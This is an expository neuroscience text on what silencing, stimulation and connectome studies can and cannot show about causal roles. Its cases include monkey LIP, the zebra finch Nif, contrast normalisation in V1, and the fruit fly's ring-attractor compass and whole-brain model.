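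Slow compensation cannot by itself explain Katz and colleagues' result. They tracked accuracy in a moving window of 40 trials and saw no early dip. In 13 sessions they also tested the monkeys while the drug was still being infused, and found no effect then either. Any compensation that hid an effect must therefore have been almost immediate.

The tasks also differed. Katz and colleagues mostly used patches of drifting stripes instead of dots, and Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that such conspicuous motion may give a monkey less reason to add up evidence over time. Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the classic dots, but they tested these in only two sessions. Repeating their task with the larger injections would show whether the size of the silenced area or the choice of task explains the different results.

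Even the positive result does not show that LIP accumulates evidence. The clear and consistent effect was a bias, while effects on sensitivity varied between monkeys. Losing half of an accumulator would be expected to cause a bias, but people with damage to one side of the parietal cortex also tend to neglect things on the opposite side. The bias was larger when the monkeys judged the order of the targets, a task in which one of the objects to be judged lay on the affected side. That fits a problem with attending to targets at least as well as a problem with accumulating evidence.

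Katz and colleagues had suggested placing the motion itself, instead of a target, in the silenced part of the visual field. Yang Zhou and David Freedman trained monkeys to look at a green spot for one direction of motion and a red spot for the opposite one, so that the motion did not dictate the direction of the eye movement. In a University of Chicago news release about their silencing experiments, Freedman concludes that LIP matters for making sense of what the animal sees, perhaps even more than for planning its next action. On this view, LIP contributes to the decision, but its main role may be to interpret the stimulus.

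Other parts of the process may lie outside LIP. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps control eye movements, made monkeys behave as if they needed 31.9% more evidence before choosing a target on the affected side. The colliculus may therefore detect when enough evidence has accumulated, whichever area accumulates it.

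Researchers have recently tried to separate signals that ordinary tasks mix together. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026), monkeys made one saccade to show when they had decided and another to show what, while researchers recorded 3,566 LIP neurons. This design can show which neurons track the timing of a decision and which track its content, but not whether the monkey needs either group. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) adds an intervention, though in the visual areas MT and V4. The researchers measured how well local electrical activity predicted choices before and after they silenced nearby neurons. A signal that still predicts the choice after the silencing probably reaches the area from elsewhere.

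### When silencing exaggerates a part's role

Silencing a brain area can also mislead in the opposite way, by impairing a behaviour that does not depend on what the area computes. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues demonstrated this in zebra finches, which sing a learned song with a fixed sequence of syllables. A small area called Nif excites a larger one called HVC, which most researchers believe sets the song's timing.

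When the team silenced Nif on both sides with muscimol, the birds soon sang again, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of young birds. An injection slightly above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not cause the disruption. These results alone would suggest that Nif helps to produce the song. But after the team destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds resumed singing two days later with their old songs nearly unchanged. They had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the songs by practice.

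To find out what had happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. This immediately reduced HVC's activity and disrupted its normal pattern during song. The more of Nif they destroyed, the greater the disruption. Activity between songs returned over several hours, and by the second day the song was reliably back to normal. In a computer model, neurons that adjusted their own excitability after losing Nif's input produced a similar recovery.

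The team calls Nif's role in singing permissive, meaning that HVC needs Nif's input to keep working normally at that moment, but the input carries no essential information about the song. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif resembles unit C in the four-unit network, except that HVC can adjust to losing Nif. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), researchers used light to disturb the endings of Nif's fibres in HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time in four singing birds, and the song did not measurably change. This fits a permissive role, because if Nif were sending moment-to-moment instructions, disturbing them should have altered the notes being sung.

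Rats showed the same pattern. Otchy and colleagues trained them to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing or stimulating the motor cortex ruined their performance, but rats with permanent damage to it could still do the task. One rat failed under a low dose of muscimol but performed normally ten days after the researchers destroyed the same area.

However, an animal can also recover from a lesion because other circuits take over a job that the lost area really did, so recovery does not prove that the area's role was permissive (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022, *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*). In the finches, the lack of practice and the return of HVC's old activity pattern are both evidence against a takeover. Behaviour alone would have been weaker evidence. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023) describes finches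 whose songs broke down for 30–90 days after researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The songs recovered, but some of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

Temporary and permanent interventions can have opposite effects. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) cites studies of the frontal eye field, an area that helps control where people look. Permanent damage to this area impaired people's ability to suppress eye movements, while briefly disrupting it with magnetic pulses improved that ability.

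### Silencing one side or both

One way to find out what compensates for a silenced area is to silence the likely substitute as well. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, did this in mice that had chosen a movement and were waiting to make it. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres keep up a pattern of activity specific to the coming movement. The researchers used light to silence the area briefly and then watched whether the pattern returned. Three possible arrangements predict different results:

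| How the brain might hold the plan | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Another area holds it, and premotor cortex copies it | Returns | Returns |
| A single circuit spans both sides and needs both | Lost | Lost |
| Each side holds it and can restore the other | Returns | Lost |

The pattern returned quickly after the team silenced one side but not after they silenced both, as the last arrangement predicts. When they cut the fibres that join the hemispheres, each side could still maintain a plan on its own. However, the songbird results suggest that suddenly silencing both sides might also disrupt a plan held in some other area that relies on input from premotor cortex. Recording from that area during the silencing would test this.

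Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP in only one hemisphere, so they could not tell whether the other LIP, the unsilenced part of the same LIP or areas in the frontal lobe had compensated. Silencing LIP in both hemispheres would help to decide, but it might not bias choices towards either side, so researchers would need to measure sensitivity instead. If sensitivity fell and then recovered while both areas stayed silent, the compensation would have to come from outside LIP.

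## Contrast normalisation in visual cortex

The leading account of how neurons handle visual contrast is the normalisation model, an equation that, like the drift-diffusion model, does not specify a mechanism. Vision scientists have used it since the early 1990s to describe how neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to patterns. It fits recordings from many brain areas and species, but researchers still disagree about how V1 produces the responses it describes. Philosophers disagree about whether such an equation can explain anything before the mechanism is known.

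### The equation

V1 receives signals from the eyes through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus. A typical V1 neuron responds to stripes at one orientation in one small region of the visual field. Experimenters test it with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars, and vary the contrast between the bars.

The model starts from a neuron's drive, *D*, the excitation that it receives from the stimulus. It divides this by a constant plus the pooled activity of the neuron and its neighbours:

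*R* = *R*max × *D*ⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ*D*ₖⁿ)

*R* is the neuron's response and *R*max its maximum. The sum runs over the drives *D*ₖ to all the neurons in the pool. The constant σ sets how much drive the neuron needs before its response levels off, and the exponent *n* averages about 2 in V1. Because the pool contains neurons that prefer many orientations, any grating adds to the sum.

Suppose that *n* is 2, σ is 10, and a grating at the neuron's preferred orientation gives a drive of 10 to both the neuron and the pool. The response is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5 of the maximum. A second grating at right angles to the first does not drive the neuron but adds an equal drive to the pool, so the response falls to 100 / (100 + 100 + 100), or 0.33. Physiologists record this effect in V1 and call it cross-orientation suppression.

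The model also predicts saturation, the levelling-off of responses at high contrast. With a single grating, doubling the drive from 10 to 20 raises the response from 0.5 to 0.8, but doubling it again adds only 0.14. V1 neurons level off at about the same contrast when the grating is tilted away from their preferred orientation, even though they are then firing well below their maximum. A limit on firing rate can't explain this, but the model predicts it because the pool responds to contrast at every orientation.

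Normalisation also makes the less obvious prediction that a tilted grating which weakly excites the neuron on its own will reduce the neuron's response to the preferred grating when the two are shown together. Suppose, for simplicity, that the exponent is 1, the preferred grating adds 50 to both the drive and the pool, and the tilted one adds 10 to the drive and 50 to the pool. The response is 10/60, or 0.17, to the tilted grating alone, 50/60, or 0.83, to the preferred grating alone, and 60/110, or 0.55, to both together. Recordings from V1 confirm this suppression.

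The equation can also account for some of what people see. A textured patch appears to have less contrast when a high-contrast texture surrounds it. In the equation, the surround adds to the pool and so reduces the response to the patch. This explanation also assumes that apparent contrast rises with the average activity of the neurons that respond to the patch.

### How V1 might divide

Researchers first proposed shunting inhibition as the mechanism in V1. Inhibitory neurons would open membrane channels that let current leak out of a cell without themselves pushing its voltage up or down. By Ohm's law, the voltage change is *V* = *I*/*g*, where *I* is the input current and *g* is the membrane's conductance, so doubling the conductance halves the response. If the pool's activity controlled the conductance, the cell would divide its input by that activity.

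A leakier membrane also reacts faster, so responses should become briefer as well as smaller. This happens in the retina and LGN, but the evidence from V1 is less favourable. Conductance there rises with contrast, but the size of the rise depends on the grating's orientation, which it should not if the normalisation pool responds to all orientations. Stronger evidence against this mechanism comes from cats, where blocking the receptors through which the inhibition would mainly act did not affect saturation or cross-orientation suppression.

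Cross-orientation suppression may instead begin before signals reach the cortex. LGN cells respond less and less to each further increase in contrast, and their firing cannot fall below zero. When two gratings overlap to form a plaid, their bars reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. Because of the limits on LGN firing, a V1 neuron can receive weaker input from the LGN during the plaid than during its preferred grating alone. The suppression would then not require any neuron to add up its neighbours' activity or divide by the total.

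To test this, Barbera, Priebe and Glickfeld (2022), in *Feedforward mechanisms of cross-orientation interactions in mouse V1*, silenced the cortex and measured the input still arriving from the thalamus. They used light to excite inhibitory neurons in V1, which suppressed the excitatory ones, and recorded the currents entering 16 cells. Their masking index compares the response to a plaid with the sum of the responses to its two gratings. It is zero if the two are equal and negative if the plaid's response is smaller. The average index was −0.22 with the cortex active, which means the plaid produced about 64% of the sum, and −0.23 with the cortex silenced. If interactions within the cortex had caused the suppression, silencing it should have brought the index close to zero.

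Another of the team's experiments was more consistent with a cortical contribution. They showed mice one of the gratings for two minutes, after which neurons that preferred it barely responded to it. In the remaining neurons that the plaid had suppressed, the average index moved from −0.61 to −0.37, so suppression weakened but did not disappear. The long exposure may also have affected the LGN, so this change is not clear evidence that the cortex contributes.

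Barbera and colleagues also found that some neurons' responses to a plaid exceeded the sum of their responses to its two gratings, and that shifting one grating sideways could turn suppression into enhancement in the same neuron. Their model of LGN input predicts this for neurons with only a weak preference for orientation. The usual form of the normalisation equation predicts the same response wherever the bars fall, because it includes the contrast of each grating but not the alignment of the bars.

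Other proposals give the cortex a larger role. V1 neurons excite one another, which amplifies signals from the LGN. If the circuit amplifies strong signals less than weak ones, the result can look like division. Heeger and Zemlianova (2020), in *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity*, present a circuit model that normalises through such recurrent connections. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that V1 uses it. Some experimental support comes from mice. Sato, Haider and colleagues stimulated visual cortex with light while recording inside individual cells, and found that normalisation resulted from a decrease in excitation, not an increase in inhibition.

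Experiments that drive V1 directly with light have given mixed results. In mice, *Feedforward Inhibition Allows Input Summation to Vary in Recurrent Cortical Networks* reports that responses to direct stimulation added together, which suggests that normalisation depends partly on signals from outside V1. In macaques, *Inferring neural circuit properties from optogenetic stimulation* reports that exciting V1 neurons raised activity in some places and lowered it in others. Strong suppression followed when the light went off, as expected if the excited neurons had recruited inhibitory ones. The sources of normalisation may also combine. *Mechanistic basis of dynamic and heterogeneous divisive normalization in visual cortex* (2025) links differences in suppression between mouse neurons to input from both the local cortex and below the cortex.

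### One equation, several mechanisms

The same equation describes how fruit flies process smells. Receptor neurons pass signals to neurons in the antennal lobe, the first smell-processing area of the fly's brain. An odour that does not drive an antennal-lobe neuron can still reduce that neuron's response to an odour that does. The equation fits these responses if the pool consists of the other receptor neurons. Blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA greatly reduces the suppression, which it does not do in cat V1. The inhibition seems to act on the receptor neurons' endings in the antennal lobe.

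Inhibition also affects how cells in the hippocampus combine their inputs. *Precise excitation-inhibition balance controls gain and timing in the hippocampus* reports that blocking inhibition brought the responses of eight cells closer to the sum of their inputs.

Even V1 may use more than one mechanism. A grating that surrounds a neuron's preferred region can suppress its response, which is called surround suppression. This suppression starts later than cross-orientation suppression and depends more on orientation, and both differences suggest a cortical source. *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* (2014) compared macaque V1 with and without feedback from the neighbouring areas V2 and V3, and found that feedback widens the region over which normalisation acts.

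| System | What adds to the pool | Likely source of the division | Effect of blocking inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly antennal lobe | A second odour | Inhibition of incoming nerve endings | Much less suppression |
| Hippocampus | Additional inputs | Inhibition that grows with excitation | Less normalisation |
| V1, overlapping gratings | A grating at another orientation | Largely input from the LGN | No effect in cats |
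| V1, surrounding grating | A grating outside the preferred region | Cortical circuits, including feedback | Disputed |

A good fit to the equation therefore does not identify the mechanism, and showing that inhibition performs the division in flies is not evidence that it does so in V1.

### What the equation explains

In 2011 Craver and fellow philosopher David Kaplan proposed the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, under which a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Otherwise the model only describes the phenomenon. *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* (Brun, Konsman and Polger, 2024) illustrates the requirement with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how the permeability of a neuron's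 membrane to sodium and potassium changes during a spike. Craver had argued that these equations only summarised data until biologists discovered the ion channels that correspond to their variables.

Having several mechanisms is compatible with this requirement, because each system can have its own mapping. In the fly, the pool corresponds to the other receptor neurons and the division corresponds to inhibition at the nerve endings, so the equation comes close to meeting the requirement. In V1, it may fail for cross-orientation suppression. If that suppression comes from limits on LGN firing, no part of the brain has to represent the sum in the denominator. The same equation would then explain responses in the fly but only describe them in V1. That conclusion is reasonable for each system, but it does not explain why such different systems behave so similarly.

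A model need not include every detail to meet this requirement. Colaço and colleagues, who include Craver, add that it has to be accurate only about the features its users attribute to the system. Someone who uses the equation to say that a second grating reduces a neuron's response is making a modest claim, which recordings often support. They would need evidence about the circuit to claim further that V1 neurons add up their neighbours' activity and divide by it.

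The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that some models explain without such a mapping. An efficient-coding explanation shows why a computation is a good way to represent information with limited resources. As Brun and colleagues describe the argument, one of Chirimuuta's examples is the Gabor model, which describes the pattern of light and dark that best excites a V1 neuron. The model deliberately omits the biophysics, but researchers can still use it to work out how the neuron's behaviour would change under other conditions. Supporters of mechanistic explanation test causal explanations by whether they allow this kind of inference.

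Normalisation fits this account well. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and division lets it use that range to signal differences within a scene instead of the scene's overall contrast. Nearby parts of natural images also tend to be alike, so neurons that respond to them tend to be active together, and division can reduce this redundancy. In flies, antennal-lobe neurons respond more independently of one another than the receptor neurons that provide their input. A shared benefit would explain why different circuits perform the same computation, which the mapping requirement does not explain.

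However, efficiency explains why a system might normalise, not how. It cannot predict that blocking GABA will greatly reduce normalisation in the fly but not cross-orientation suppression in the cat. An efficiency explanation also needs evidence that the computation exists because of this benefit. If cross-orientation suppression in V1 follows from limits on LGN firing, it could be a by-product. The equation can still help to explain the surrounded patch, because it predicts how lowering the surround's contrast will change the patch's appearance, but it does not predict the effect of silencing any particular group of neurons.

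Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend a position between these two. They call artificial neural networks that model the visual system "runnable abstractions". Colaço and colleagues describe the mapping Cao and Yamins propose as an abstract equivalence between operations in the model and activity in the brain, but find it far from obvious how this works. Applied to normalisation, the idea would let the denominator stand for inhibition in the fly and reduced excitation in V1, so the equation could describe a real causal pattern in both.

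If the mapping is too loose, any model that fits the data counts as an explanation. One safeguard, which formal causal abstraction makes precise, is to require that interventions have matching effects in the model and the brain. Whatever the pool stands for, increasing it while leaving the neuron's drive alone should reduce the neuron's response. If the pool stands for the activity of neighbouring V1 neurons, the mouse experiments with direct stimulation count against the model, because the responses added together instead of dividing. If it stands for contrast signalled by the LGN, the model is consistent with those experiments but cannot explain why moving one grating sideways changes the response when the contrast of both gratings stays the same.

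## The fruit fly's compass and wiring diagram

Unlike the normalisation equation, the ring attractor model proposes a specific kind of circuit, a loop of neurons that can hold one direction, such as the way an animal is facing, and update it as the animal turns. Theorists proposed such networks in the 1990s to explain head-direction cells in mammals, each of which fires when the head points a particular way. These cells are spread across several brain areas, and *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) notes that nobody had measured the connections between them. The fruit fly has a similar system in which the neurons form a small physical ring, so a microscope can image all of them at once.

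### How a ring holds a direction

Imagine eight groups of neurons arranged in a circle, one for each compass heading from north round to north-west. Each group excites itself and its two neighbours. All the groups also drive inhibitory neurons, which suppress the whole ring equally. A simple rule captures both effects:

new activity = own activity + neighbours' activity − ½ × total activity of the ring

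If the result is negative, the group falls silent. Suppose a landmark sets north and its two neighbours to 1. The total is 3, so north moves to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and its neighbours to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The next groups out receive 1 − 1.5, which is negative, so they stay silent. After more rounds, north settles at 1.33 and its neighbours at 0.67, and this patch of activity, called a bump, persists without the landmark. Because every group has the same connections, a bump can settle at any of the eight headings.

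The rule also allows only one bump. If an experimenter briefly forces the south group to 4, the total rises to 6.67 and every group loses 3.33. The northern bump disappears, while south and its neighbours are left with 0.67 each and become the new bump. A weak push of 0.5 at south would fade away.

Two sets of shifter neurons move the bump when the animal turns. Each shifter neuron receives input from one place on the ring and sends its output one step around it, clockwise in one set and anticlockwise in the other. Turning makes one set more active than the other. The extra excitation raises activity on one side of the bump, and inhibition lowers it on the other. The bump's position therefore reflects the sum of the animal's turns, even in darkness, although small errors accumulate.

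### Watching the bump

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, imaged this activity in head-fixed flies walking on a floating ball, whose rotation moved a visual scene around them. The researchers recorded from E-PG or "compass" neurons, each of which receives input in one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. A single bump of activity about 82° wide followed a bright stripe as the flies turned.

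Two identical stripes produced only one bump, whereas a picture of the scene should have had two. The researchers abruptly moved a single stripe 50 times in six flies, and the bump generally moved to match. In complete darkness, the bump tracked the flies' own turning, but the error grew over time. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump usually either stayed where it was or faded and reappeared in the same place once the fly moved, sometimes after more than 30 seconds.

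Ring attractor models had predicted all of this, but other mechanisms could also explain some of it. Seelig and Jayaraman did not know how compass neurons connected to one another, and pointed out that individual cells might be able to stay active on their own. As with the ramping neurons in monkeys, recordings also could not show whether the compass neurons produced the bump or received it from another circuit.

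Before electron-microscope maps of the circuit were available, *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) predicted how it works from light-microscope images. The model assumed that two neurons connect wherever the output branches of one overlap the input branches of the other. The resulting network of 60 simulated neurons had local excitation and long-range inhibition, and it reproduced the bump's main behaviours over a wide range of connection strengths. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) identified P-EN neurons as likely shifter neurons. These neurons respond to both heading and turning speed, each is excited by turns in only one direction, and their connections to the compass neurons could move the bump in darkness.

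### Creating bumps with light

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested the ring by intervening on it. They gave the compass neurons light-sensitive channels and shone a laser for about a second on one part of the ring while imaging the rest. In 13 flies, a new bump of activity formed under the laser and the old one disappeared. When the laser went off, the new bump settled at a natural size and stayed there for several seconds or slowly drifted away. The laser did not shift the bump in 10 control flies that lacked the channels.

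The old bump did not return when the laser went off, though it should have if the compass neurons merely copied another circuit. Exciting one part of the ring also silenced another, which should not have happened if each neuron kept itself active independently. But a strong bump might have silenced other compass neurons indirectly, by blocking the visual signals sent to them. To test this, the team excited two places on the ring with light at once. They could always suppress the bump at one place by raising the power at the other, although neither bump depended on visual signals.

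A winner-take-all circuit, in which every group suppresses every other and neighbours have no special connection, could also produce a single bump. But bumps in such a circuit should sometimes vanish or jump to distant positions. In darkness, most of the artificial bumps drifted gradually to neighbouring positions. This is better evidence against jumping than against vanishing, because the researchers discarded trials as too noisy if the bump disappeared within 1.5 seconds after the laser was turned off.

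Kim and colleagues compared two ring attractor models. In their "local" model, excitation reaches only nearby neurons and inhibition is equal everywhere else. In their "global" model, the connections change smoothly from excitation to inhibition around the whole ring. Moving the bump of activity further takes a stronger input in the global model, but the same input at any distance in the local model. They placed a bump with one laser spot and then found the laser power needed to make it jump to a second spot, 90° or 180° away. The power did not differ significantly between the two distances, and the estimated input strength matched the local model.

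Failing to find a difference in ten flies does not prove that the two thresholds are equal. The global model could also explain how often the bump jumped after a visual landmark moved, if the team changed their assumptions about the visual input. The experiments therefore support a ring attractor more strongly than its local version. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called the system "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

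### Checking the wiring

Neurons whose branches overlap are not always connected. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairs of cell types in the region that contains the compass. They stimulated one type in each pair with light, recorded from the other, and used drugs to check that large responses travelled through synapses. They found fewer connections than the light-microscope images had suggested, so models like Kakaria and de Bivort's probably included some connections that do not exist.

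Electron microscopes can show synapses directly. *Coordination through Inhibition* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that connectome studies found both the loops needed to sustain a bump and the offset connections needed to move it. The basic design was therefore right, but the wiring contains more than one candidate for some of its parts.

Local excitation could come from direct connections between compass neurons or from a loop through another cell type, P-EG. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024) describes a model that produces a normal bump without P-EG neurons, which leaves open whether the two routes are redundant. Broad inhibition could come from ring neurons, which extend around the ellipsoid body, or from Δ7 neurons, which lie in a neighbouring structure. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (2023) compared models using either source or both.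 The ring-neuron and Δ7 models performed about equally well overall, although the Δ7 models produced bumps that were too broad. The two cell types may therefore be interchangeable, like units A and B in the four-unit network. The ring circuit may also differ between species. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) simulated the fly's and the locust's circuits and found that both worked as ring attractors, but the locust's used more local inhibition.

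Han and colleagues tested the ring neurons by silencing or activating two types of them in freely walking flies. The flies walked on a platform between two dark stripes for a minute before the researchers removed the stripes. Normal flies still tended to walk towards the places where the stripes had been. Manipulating each type of ring neuron impaired this memory of the stripes' positions in a different way, which suggests that the two types have different functions. The team inferred what had happened to the bump from a simulation, not from recordings.

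### Moving the bump and turning the fly

If a fly uses the bump to steer, moving the bump should make the fly turn. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) gave P-EN shifter neurons a channel that opens in response to the chemical ATP, then puffed ATP onto these neurons while flies walked on a ball. The bump jumped as if the fly had turned, though it had not. In control flies without the genetic switch for making the channel, the bump rarely jumped after a puff.

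A fly holding a straight course should turn to correct the false signal, and the flies often did. The researchers examined 18 clockwise and 35 anticlockwise jumps in four flies. The flies generally turned right after clockwise jumps and left after anticlockwise jumps, which was the direction that would bring the bump back by the shorter route. The bump returned to its starting place in 40% of trials. An earlier experiment had also found corrective turns.

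The match between jumps and turns is partly a result of the analysis, because the researchers measured turning while the bump was returning, and turning itself moves the bump. But that alone would not make the bump return by the shorter route, and a fly that was only startled by the puff would have no reason to turn in the direction that corrected the error. The experiment used few flies, so its agreement with the earlier experiment is important.

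The team also recorded from a descending neuron called DNa02, which often fired a burst just before the corrective turn. DNa02 is only two synapses from the compass neurons, so it is a plausible route from the compass to the legs, but its timing alone does not prove that the turn depends on it.

### Simulating the whole brain

The compass is only a small part of the fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain with about 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. When neuron *j* fires, it changes the input to neuron *i* by

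*w* = *s* × *n* × 0.275 millivolts

where *n* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and *s* is +1 if *j* is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The input fades within a few milliseconds, before it has had its full effect on the voltage. A rough calculation from the model's settings shows that a single spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons need several inputs close together.

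The team assigned the signs using existing predictions of each neuron's transmitter, which a machine-learning system had made from electron-microscope images. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if most of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. They tuned only one setting, the strength per synapse. They chose 0.275 millivolts so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

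The model's success in linking sugar to MN9 is therefore partly due to tuning, but the actual wiring also mattered. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only one of 100 with the weights shuffled.

The more demanding tests asked which neurons between the sensory neurons and MN9 were involved. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis extend. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond and that eight could drive MN9. Of the five that flies need for a normal feeding response to sugar, it identified three, using a 20% fall in MN9's firing as the threshold. The team then compared the model with new experiments in which they activated or silenced neurons with light:

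| Question about each cell type | Predicted "yes" | Correct | Predicted "no" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does activating it extend the proboscis? | 11 | 10 | 95 | 91 |
| Does silencing it weaken the response to water? | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the activation experiment, 14 of the 106 cell types triggered proboscis extension. The model correctly identified ten of them, with only one false positive. That is more impressive than its overall accuracy of 95%, because always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with experiment, but the figure falls to 84% if the activation experiment is excluded.

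Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also correctly identified the main neurons in a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to aBN1, a neuron in this circuit: JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78. Although these counts are similar, the model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings confirmed it. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three allowed JO-F to activate aBN1. The team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

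Silencing single neurons in the model usually had less effect when the sugar signal was strong. This is another case of overdetermination, since a neuron can be necessary for feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, even though the wiring is the same.

### Why wiring does not fix causal strength

Shiu and colleagues' model wrongly predicted that an inhibitory neuron called Phantom could not drive MN9. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so activating it may release MN9 from suppression. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was no suppression to release. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea. It leaves out signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and disrupting a gene needed to process them had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

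The model was less sensitive to the strength of synapses than to their signs. Changing the strength by 30% in either direction lowered overall agreement with experiment from 91% to 85–88%. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, the model no longer predicted that bitter taste suppresses feeding, and false alarms in the activation experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

The wiring diagram does not show whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues treat neurons that release serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, whereas another model based on the FlyWire connectome, in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024), treats them as inhibitory. Both choices are simplifications, because a transmitter's effect depends on the receptors of the cell that receives it.

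Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, review other reasons why synapse counts do not translate directly into causal strength. A connectome shows one brain at one moment, but synapses can change with experience. It also leaves out neuromodulators and how easily each neuron fires. They consider a connectome necessary but not sufficient for understanding a brain, and compare it to the wiring diagram of a microprocessor.

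Wiring can still suggest precise experiments. In one of Kyllmann and Keesey's examples, the connectome revealed two kinds of inhibitory neuron, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2. Each kind receives input from one of two visual pathways and inhibits the other, so together they could work as a switch. The connectome also linked this switch to neurons involved in aggression, and experiments later showed that aggression triggered with light depended on the switch. In another case, researchers used wiring to predict that neurons called Dm3 help flies see shapes, and recordings later supported the prediction.

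### Measuring causal strength with random light

Pospisil and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each neuron in a living fly affects every other neuron. They call the complete set of measurements an "effectome". Recordings alone would not be enough because, as in the refusal example, a shared cause can confound them. If neuron Z excites both X and Y, X's activity will predict Y's even if X has no effect on Y, and recording for longer won't fix this.

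The proposed solution is an instrumental variable, a statistical tool that economists also use when they cannot run a controlled experiment. It is something that changes X, has no link to the confounders, and can affect Y only through X. Laser light that flickers at random could meet these conditions if X carries a light-sensitive channel. For one laser and one stimulated neuron, the estimated effect of X on Y is

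*β* = Cov(*L*ₜ, *Y*ₜ₊₁) / Cov(*L*ₜ, *X*ₜ)

where *L*ₜ is the light at time *t*, and covariance (Cov) measures how far two quantities vary together. If a unit of light raises X by 2 and, a moment later, raises Y by 1, then *β* is 0.5. Z still affects both neurons, but the flicker is unrelated to Z, so Z's influence averages out. In a simulation with a confounder and no real connection, ordinary regression settled on a positive effect, while this method correctly settled on zero.

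The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The light reaches Y only through X.** If it also excites another neuron that connects to Y, the estimate will credit X with that neuron's effect.
- **The researchers can vary each stimulated neuron independently.** If two neurons always receive the same flicker, the data cannot identify their separate effects.
- **The recordings are fast enough.** Otherwise, signals that pass through intermediate neurons will look like direct effects.
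- **The effects are roughly linear.** Neurons respond differently in different states, so each estimate describes small changes around the brain's current state, not a fixed strength.

Estimating every effect separately would also take too many measurements. The fly's brain has more than 10 billion ordered pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues therefore use the connectome as a starting guess, which they revise to fit the data. They initially assume no direct effect between unconnected neurons and an effect proportional to the signed synapse count between connected ones. In simulations, leaving out the connectome made the error at least ten times as large for the same amount of data. But the team generated the simulated "true" strengths by randomly varying the connectome's values, so the benefit would be smaller if real strengths differ more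 from synapse counts than the simulated ones did.

The researchers also used the wiring to choose which circuits to measure first, by finding groups of neurons whose connections should sustain the strongest patterns of activity. On average, each of the top ten patterns depended mainly on about 50 neurons. A lower-ranked pattern involved R4d neurons, a type of ring neuron that carries visual information to the ellipsoid body. These neurons inhibit one another, and in a simulation the one with the strongest input silenced the rest. If this happens in a living fly, it could help select which landmark guides the compass.

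When Pospisil and colleagues published the method in 2024, they had tested it only in simulations. A real test would require stimulating neurons independently, recording their voltages at high speed and matching each one to the connectome. Researchers had developed techniques for each step but had not yet combined them in flies. The compass would be a useful test case because the method could measure how strongly ring neurons and Δ7 neurons each inhibit the compass neurons. Researchers would still have to silence each type, and then both together, to find out which are necessary for the bump.

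## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

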